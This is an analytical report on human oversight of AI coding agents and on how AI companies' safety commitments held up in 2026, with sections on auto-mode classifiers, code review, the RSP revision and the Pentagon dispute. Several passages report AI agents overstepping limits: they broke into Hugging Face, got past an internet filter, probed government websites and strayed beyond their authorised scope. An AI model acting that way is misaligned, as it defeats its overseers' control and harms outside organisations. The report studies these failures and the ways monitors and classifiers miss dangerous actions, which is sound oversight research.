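The classifier missed 11 per cent of the planted commands. In Anthropic's earlier test on 52 real actions that had gone further than the user wanted, it missed 17 per cent, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of these misses, the classifier had identified the danger but mistaken something the user said for permission. Anthropic wrote then that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for anyone who reviews every action carefully. It still advises people to check high-stakes changes to live systems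 themselves.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged. A model graded them for serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, and found it in 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of the auto mode sessions. Auto mode's classifier may not account for the whole difference, because users chose their own mode and the software may have flagged different kinds of session in each.

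The change also benefits Anthropic commercially, since business customers who adopted auto mode completed about 25 per cent more code changes. An independent repeat of the experiment would therefore be valuable.

### Approving less and interrupting more

Even before auto mode, many users had stopped approving actions one at a time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent.

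Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.) Anthropic argues that experienced users have moved from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. But The Decoder, in *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, says that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

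The reasons for interrupting only partly support Anthropic's interpretation. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32 per cent supplied missing technical context or a correction, and 17 per cent came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In others, users already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. Some of these interruptions may have prevented harm, but many were routine management of the work. Claude also classified the reasons, and nobody read the conversations to check its classifications.

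How closely people can watch an agent depends on how long it works. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, which is easy to follow. By January 2026, one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes, and few people would watch a screen for that long.

The shift is reasonable for work that someone can undo, such as editing files in a project that keeps every earlier version. If users catch as few dangerous commands as the testers did, they lose little protection when they stop approving each action. But an interruption will usually come too late to stop an action such as deleting a live database. Users who switch off all approvals, with no classifier or other barrier in their place, therefore replace a weak control over their most dangerous actions with one that rarely works in time.

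Anthropic's figures also compare people with different amounts of experience, and those who stay for 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the start. To find out whether they supervise better or worse than beginners, researchers would have to plant dangerous actions in sessions that users are only watching and count how many the users stop.

### Code review at twice the volume

Programmers have a second chance to check an agent's work when they review the finished code. In most companies a programmer submits changes as a pull request, which a colleague reads before merging it into the main code.

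*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By the end of the study, the company labelled about 90 per cent of pull requests as written by AI.

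| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests reviewed by software | about 19% | about 84% |

Output per developer rose to 2.09 times its earlier level. AI caused only part of that rise, and the main estimate of its effect is an increase to 1.46 times the earlier level. The company also had more active developers, so total output rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times.

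The percentages make the reviewers look lazier than they were. If 21 per cent of a volume 3.1 times as large received comments, reviewers commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before:

3.1 × 21 ÷ 39 ≈ 1.7.

But the share that nobody reviewed had grown from 11 to 32 per cent, so the number of unreviewed pull requests rose about ninefold:

3.1 × 32 ÷ 11 ≈ 9.

Some of this was deliberate policy rather than procedural drift, because late in the study the company began sending some changes through automated review and approval. The problem was mainly the volume of code to review, and reviewers weren't especially careless with AI's code. Compared with other pull requests by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were about as likely to get a human review, received about 9 per cent more comments and took about 20 per cent longer to merge after the first review.

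Evidence from open-source projects is mixed on how closely people check code written by or with AI. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests written jointly by people and AI were closed without an explicit review. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merged faster than people's, though those from four of the five agents studied drew more comments. Comments are only a rough measure of care, since a reviewer may read a change closely and have nothing to say.

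### Why the revert rate can stay flat

Despite the thinner review, the company's merge rate was roughly steady, and the share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly. The remaining human review and the new automated review may have been good enough, or they may have been missing more defects that nobody had noticed yet.

A revert happens only after somebody notices a problem. If people always undo a defective change once they notice it, then

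revert rate = share of changes with defects × share of defects that someone notices.

Suppose 4 per cent of changes are defective, and people notice and revert half of those. The revert rate is 2 per cent. If the defect rate doubles to 8 per cent but people now notice only a quarter of the defects, the revert rate is still 2 per cent. People who read less of the code may well notice fewer defects, so the defect rate could rise while the share that people notice falls.

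A third possibility is that the old review prevented few defects, so losing some of it would have little effect. About half of all pull requests already got an approval without a comment before the company set its target.

He and colleagues looked for other signs of trouble. Developers were more likely to submit a bug fix in the week after merging an AI-written change, but they were also more likely to submit a new feature, which suggests they were simply busier. The researchers also estimated that bug fixes per developer had grown 2.6 times with AI use, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. They had no record of which bugs were new, so the extra fixes could be repairs to AI-written code or fixes for a backlog of older bugs. They conclude that quality didn't suddenly collapse, but accept that their measures miss security incidents and code that is becoming harder to maintain.

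The merge rate is even less informative, because a reviewer who approves everything would raise it.

A company could learn more by having experienced engineers re-examine a random sample of merged changes, or by planting defects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) describes a related proposal called oversight red-teaming, in which an AI company directs a model to sabotage the company's research and checks whether its safeguards detect the sabotage. With planted defects or directed sabotage, unlike with a revert rate, the company knows how many problems there were to find.

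### When supervision is possible

People often call all these arrangements "human oversight". In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) argue that the phrase combines control with oversight, which are different. Control acts before or during an operation to prevent a failure. Oversight detects failures, corrects them or gives people reasons to avoid them, and it mostly works afterwards or through policy. Oversight can prevent harm only if it leads to control in time.

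When an AI agent must ask a person to approve a command before running it, that person is a "human in the loop" and exercises control. A user who watches the agent and can interrupt it is a "human on the loop", whose oversight becomes control only when they stop the agent. Reading the logs afterwards is only oversight, because it may prevent later accidents but not one that has already happened.

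Manheim and Homewood say that active supervision works only if the person understands the system well enough to recognise a failure and has time to act before it does harm. Fuel injection in a car engine happens much too fast for a person to intervene, so engineers build limits into the equipment. Manheim and Homewood consider real-time oversight of AI's changes to complex software "not meaningful", because even the software's developers often don't understand what a change will do.

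That conclusion is probably too strong for simple actions. A programmer may be unable to predict the effects of a 500-line change, but he can understand a command that deletes a folder if he reads it. The conclusion fits large code changes better, and for those Manheim and Homewood point to tests and formal guarantees. Their argument is conceptual, so it doesn't establish how many problems reviewers catch in practice.

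They suggest a simple measure for cases where nothing better exists: coverage × detection × remediation. Claude Code's old approval requests make a rough example. If a quarter of sessions had no requests, users caught 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands in the rest, and a rejected command never ran, the approvals prevented about

0.75 × 0.136 × 1 ≈ 0.10,

or 10 per cent of the dangerous commands. This assumes that dangerous commands were equally common in both kinds of session and that users behaved like the testers. A statement that "a human approves every action" would have concealed both the missing coverage and the poor detection.

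People might read approval requests more carefully if software sent them only for irreversible actions. Anthropic estimates, from classifications made by its model Claude, that only 0.8 per cent of the actions agents take through its public programming interface appear irreversible. At that rate, a person would see about one request for every 125 actions. The software would first have to identify the irreversible actions correctly.

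Technical limits can provide protection without anyone's constant attention. A sandbox, for example, isolates an agent from outside networks and systems. But someone has to configure the sandbox correctly and verify the configuration. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that misconfigured tests had allowed its models to reach real organisations.

Manheim and Homewood want developers to document, for each method of supervision, the risk it addresses, what the person does, the conditions it needs, how it can fail and when someone will review it. The Department of Energy's standard calls for much the same information about important rules in nuclear plants. Manheim and Homewood add that supervision may be impossible for some systems, in which case adding a person to the process gives false assurance.

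### Testing whether reviewers understand

Reviewers' understanding can also decline. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers learned a new programming library. Those who used AI became worse at understanding concepts, reading code and finding bugs, and on average were not significantly faster. If the same happens to programmers at work, more use of AI could gradually weaken the skills of the people who are supposed to check it.

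Some researchers at AI companies say they already rely on models to examine other models' work. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more. Bodkin and colleagues consider approval meaningless if the approver doesn't understand the work, and propose a "comprehension audit" to find out whether approvers do understand it.

An independent auditor would select a piece of research, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and the people responsible would have to explain it without help from AI. They would need to understand its design and how it works thoroughly, but wouldn't have to explain behaviour that nobody in the field understands. If they failed, they would have to pause that work, and any release that depended on it, until they had fixed the problem. Repeated failures would suspend their unit's permission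 to release anything.

Oral exams were a poor test of whether nuclear workers followed the rules, but they are better suited to testing understanding. A team could still approve a change without reading it and study it only after learning of the audit, so auditors would need to give little notice. The possibility of an audit might also make people more careful beforehand. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more thoroughly.

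The proposal is untested, and its cost would depend on how often a company ran the audits. Its main advantage over counting approvals is that a failed audit would stop the work. That would give a manager under pressure to release a model a reason to want fewer audits or easier questions, so Bodkin and colleagues want the auditors to be independent.

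## AI companies' usage rules and commitments under pressure

An AI company can weaken a safety commitment openly or silently. Suppose it has promised to test every new model for four weeks before release. It could revise the promise openly by announcing that two weeks will be enough, and outsiders could then ask why. It could also let the promise lapse silently, leaving it on the website while managers allow three weeks of testing for one urgent release and two for the next.

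A company that cuts its testing from four weeks to two can announce the change or let its commitment lapse silently. After a silent lapse, customers and regulators still believe that testing takes four weeks, so they may rely on protection they don't have. This is procedural drift in a company's promises, and competition could cause it much as Rasmussen thought cost pressure causes drift in industry.

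A policy revision made openly can still be dangerous, as NASA's official waivers for O-ring damage were. Anyone judging a revised policy has to compare it with the danger it was written to prevent, as well as with the previous version.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic openly revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for preventing catastrophic harm from its models. The first version, from September 2023, set out in advance which model capabilities would require stricter safeguards, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI, describes this as a commitment to pause development and deployment if the safeguards weren't ready in time.

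Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment. Anthropic (2026) explained that the thresholds had been hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't establish that the risk was high. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before the studies finished.

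Anthropic had also hoped that its thresholds would help persuade governments and rivals to act, but they mostly hadn't. Some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic added in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Williams and Freund also note that under the old policy, crossing a threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause, which gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that it had crossed one.

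Anthropic kept its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons and promised to maintain them whatever its rivals do. It moved stronger measures, such as security good enough to stop most governments from stealing a model, to a list of recommendations for the whole industry. It also promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals, and to grade its own progress on them.

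Anthropic still commits to delaying a model in two situations, both of which depend on competitors. Both apply to "highly capable" models, which could compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic will delay if it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will also delay if all the competitors with such models have strong safeguards and its own are weaker. If the race is close and even one of those competitors has weak safeguards, neither condition is met, although a pause may be most needed then. Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but that doesn't commit it to pausing.

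### How much the old pledge was worth

Anthropic's old pledge was weaker than many people thought. The first version let the company loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency. The second let it lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund doubted that the company would ever have paused, and they concluded that being honest about this was better than making a promise it wouldn't keep.

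However, a requirement can be useful even if managers would eventually have waived it. Anthropic says its old policy pushed staff to build better classifiers because they couldn't launch a model without them. The new roadmap sets public goals meant to have the same effect, but the company can miss a goal and still launch.

Williams and Freund also worried that a report admitting a high risk and then justifying the model's release would attract less attention than a pause, which would have been a believable warning because it was costly. They were also concerned that other companies that had copied Anthropic's framework might now weaken theirs without adding the new reports. Version 3.0 required outside experts to review a Risk Report only if it covered a highly capable model and left out information that a safety researcher would consider important. A revision in April also let the Long-Term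 Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, request a review.

A smaller change shows why the timing of a revision matters. Under the previous version, once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to explain in writing how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't reached this threshold, but said that confidently ruling it out was becoming harder. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold and kept only the higher one, for a model that doubles the pace of progress.

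Anthropic removed the threshold openly. It also published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, and its Risk Reports may cover much of the same material. But a company that removes a threshold just as its models approach it should expect people to ask whether the danger has changed or the company has only changed its standard.

Anthropic made a similar change in May 2025, the month it first activated its stricter safeguards. It amended a footnote so that the security standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. Previously, the footnote had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The company called the revision minor.

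The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions between February and 8 July 2026. Anthropic publishes marked-up copies of many versions, so readers can follow each step, but they would have to compare the latest version with the first to see the total change.

### The Pentagon asks for "all lawful uses"

On the day version 3.0 took effect, the US government was pressing Anthropic to give up two other limits. The Department of Defense, now called the Department of War, started using Claude in 2024, according to a court order reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still banned mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", meaning the use of weapons that attack without human control.

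The dates up to March come mainly from an appeals court opinion summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, tells his department to put "any lawful use" terms in AI contracts |
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic until 27 February to accept "all lawful uses" |
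| 26 February | Anthropic refuses |
| 27 February | OpenAI reaches its own agreement with the department |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally declares Claude a significant supply chain risk |
| 6 March | The department orders its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days |
| 26 March | A judge in California rules for Anthropic at an early stage |
| 8 April | An appeals court in Washington refuses to suspend a separate designation |
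| 27 August | The California judge finds one designation unlawful |
| 25 September | The Washington court upholds the other by two votes to one |

A supply chain risk designation lets the department exclude a company's products from its own systems and from the work contractors do for it. The label normally applies to firms with ties to foreign adversaries, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

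The government argued that elected leaders and their officials should decide how the military operates. AFPI, a think tank that filed a brief supporting the government, objected to a supplier "reserving a private veto over lawful operations". A Pentagon spokesman quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement.

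The department was also worried about who would interpret the bans, even though the bans themselves should have been little burden if it didn't want these uses. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the government's evidence that, at one agency, Claude had declined to answer researchers' questions and Anthropic had said that a possible operation would break its terms. The department feared that a refusal during active operations could lead to deaths.

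Anthropic argued that the law covered only malicious suppliers, that it was not one, and that the government was punishing it for speaking publicly. A separate ban gives more protection than a term that allows every lawful use, because the ban stays the same even if Congress changes the law or government lawyers interpret it more loosely.

The government has a better claim than a company to decide military policy. But Anthropic's refusal didn't stop the department from finding another supplier, which it did the next day. The designation went further than declining to buy Claude, because it also restricted what contractors could use.

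The dispute also shows a drawback of building limits into a model. A trained limit is harder to waive than a contract term, which helps Anthropic enforce it, but to a military commander it means the model might refuse at the wrong moment. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the appeals court agreed Claude's training could constrain operations even if Anthropic had no access to the model after deployment.

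### OpenAI's contract and its amendment

OpenAI accepted a contract allowing "all lawful purposes" and tried to protect its limits in other ways. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three uses OpenAI won't support: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

The contract wording OpenAI published is narrower than this list. It forbids using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. If department policy stopped requiring human control, that sentence alone might no longer forbid the use. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to today's laws and policies, so later changes won't loosen it. The published extract gives a date for the department's directive on autonomous weapons, January 2023, but none for the phrase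 about human control. The full contract may clarify this.

The first version ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. Critics found this vague, and on 2 March OpenAI published additional terms that forbid intentional domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals", including through personal data that the government buys. OpenAI said the department had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, wouldn't use the service without a new agreement.

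OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the original Pentagon deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The next day, OpenAI and the Pentagon reportedly still hadn't signed the amendment (SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns*, 2026, citing Axios). The Intercept (2026) argued that the company's muddled statements had only raised more questions. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" could still allow surveillance that officials describe as incidental. But public criticism did make the contract stricter within days, so pressure doesn't always weaken a rule.

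### Who can check a classified network

OpenAI says it can "independently verify" that the department respects its limits. It runs the models on cloud servers with its own classifiers, and some of its staff have security clearance. If these arrangements work as OpenAI describes, they are stronger than a usage policy alone, because the company can see a prohibited request and may be able to block it.

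But a classifier may not be able to distinguish a list of foreign suspects' names from a list of American protesters' names. OpenAI also argues that its models can't power fully autonomous weapons because they run only in the cloud, not on the weapons. That is an obstacle for a drone that loses its connection, but one with a working data link could in principle take instructions from a distant server.

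OpenAI could end the contract if the department broke the terms, though it doesn't expect this to happen. Given how the department treated Anthropic, OpenAI could lose much more than the contract if it pulled out over a disputed use. Its cleared staff might detect a violation but struggle to act on it, and secrecy would limit what they could tell the public.

Anthropic may have been less able to see how its models were used. The government abandoned its claim that the company could manipulate its government model after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). A company that can't alter a deployed model might still get usage logs, but it may have few ways to do so. Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reports that the Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war even after talks collapsed. Because the two bans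 cover only some military uses, this doesn't show that anyone broke them, and the public can't tell whether anyone did.

Much of the evidence is therefore in the hands of the department, which is also the customer that the limits are supposed to restrain.

### Where the dispute stands

The courts disagreed mainly because they applied different laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that one designation was invalid and amounted to unconstitutional retaliation. The law in her case concerns the risk that an "adversary" may compromise a system. The law before the Washington court covers "any person", and the majority decided it required no hostile motive. The dissenting judge thought it did, according to Steptoe.

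On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, but based this on only three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings for the executive.

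The case was still open going into the last week of November 2026. An injunction blocked one designation, but the department could still exclude Claude under the other. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk and that the department wasn't using Claude for "war activities". He complained that the company's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Those restrictions would be much broader than the two bans the court described, and the public statements don't explain the difference.

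Anthropic's refusal is good evidence that a company will sometimes keep a rule despite serious consequences. But Hegseth made an explicit demand with a deadline, so the company had to decide. Someone who shortens a test by two days to meet a launch date may not notice that they are deciding whether to follow the rule.

### Looking for silent lapses

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy and reported several lapses. It had finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. Some evaluations left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step. In one area, staff hadn't designed the tests to establish the safety margin the policy mentioned. Anthropic judged that all these lapses posed minimal risk.

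The missed deadline was the easiest lapse to detect and probably the least important. A test that fails to reveal everything a model can do is more worrying, because it may make a dangerous model look safe. The record would still show a completed test with a date and a result, much as a hospital's records could show a completed surgical checklist.

Anthropic then extended the interval between evaluations to six months, partly to avoid rushed work. Changing an unworkable rule is better than continuing to break it, but the extension also weakened a safeguard, because the shorter interval had limited how much a model could improve before the next test.

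*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) used a detailed rubric to score 16 companies on eight commitments from 2023, based on what each company had publicly disclosed. The average score was 53 per cent, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3 per cent.

Scores were lowest for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it. The average was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero. The other five must therefore have averaged

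16 × 17 ÷ 5 ≈ 54 per cent,

which is close to the overall average for all commitments. The low figure comes mostly from companies that had disclosed nothing that earned a point.

A company that scores zero may have poor security, or it may have good security that it hasn't disclosed. The researchers want companies to disclose, in a form others can verify, how they meet their commitments. A company's disclosure score could also rise while its practice gets worse, if it writes more about its safeguards but spends less on them.

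Researchers can't detect erosion from a single round of scores. A company that scores 50 per cent may have slipped from 90 or may never have done better. The low rate at which airline pilots go around from unstable approaches leaves the same uncertainty. To detect erosion at AI companies, researchers would have to repeat the scoring with the same rubric and check some of the answers against internal records.

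### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI stopped some of its own work several times in 2026. In July, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. In August, OpenAI announced it had paused part of its training for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its account in *Path to Astra* (2026).

In September it paused other training and tool use for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India attributed the pause to an agent that had got past an internet filter during training, while the Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. Later that month, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within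 the scope people had authorised.

OpenAI probably gave up a good deal by making these decisions, and they show that a leading company will delay its work for safety in some circumstances. But each decision followed an incident or a failed test, so they are weaker evidence about what the company does when a rule is inconvenient and nothing has gone wrong. The number of pauses is also a poor measure of caution, because a company that tested less would find fewer reasons to pause.

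### Records that would reveal a lapse

Most of the useful evidence about silent lapses is inside the companies.

| What to count | Who has the records | Possible sign of erosion |
|---|---|---|
| Days of safety testing before each release | The company, and outside testers for their own part | Testing gets shorter while the policy stays the same |
| Methods used in each test | The company, with some details in published reports | Weaker methods under the same test name |
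| Customers exempt from a safeguard | The company | Exemptions continue after the reason for them has gone |
| Staff reports of broken commitments | The people who receive them and, at Anthropic, the board | The same problem returns every few months |
| Flagged requests on classified networks | The department and any company staff with access | Reviewers investigate a smaller share of them |

Anthropic's policy provides for some of this monitoring. Staff can report a possible breach anonymously, and the board receives an update every quarter. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether they reduced the risk. Version 3.0 doesn't require Anthropic to publish the updates or the review.

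Even a short series of figures could be informative. Suppose that a company published the number of days it spent testing each model, and that five releases in a row each got less time than the one before. If testing times were only varying at random, the chance of that order would be

1 ÷ (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 1 in 120.

The decline might still be harmless, because better software can run the same tests in less time. The company could support that explanation by publishing the list of tests alongside the number of days.
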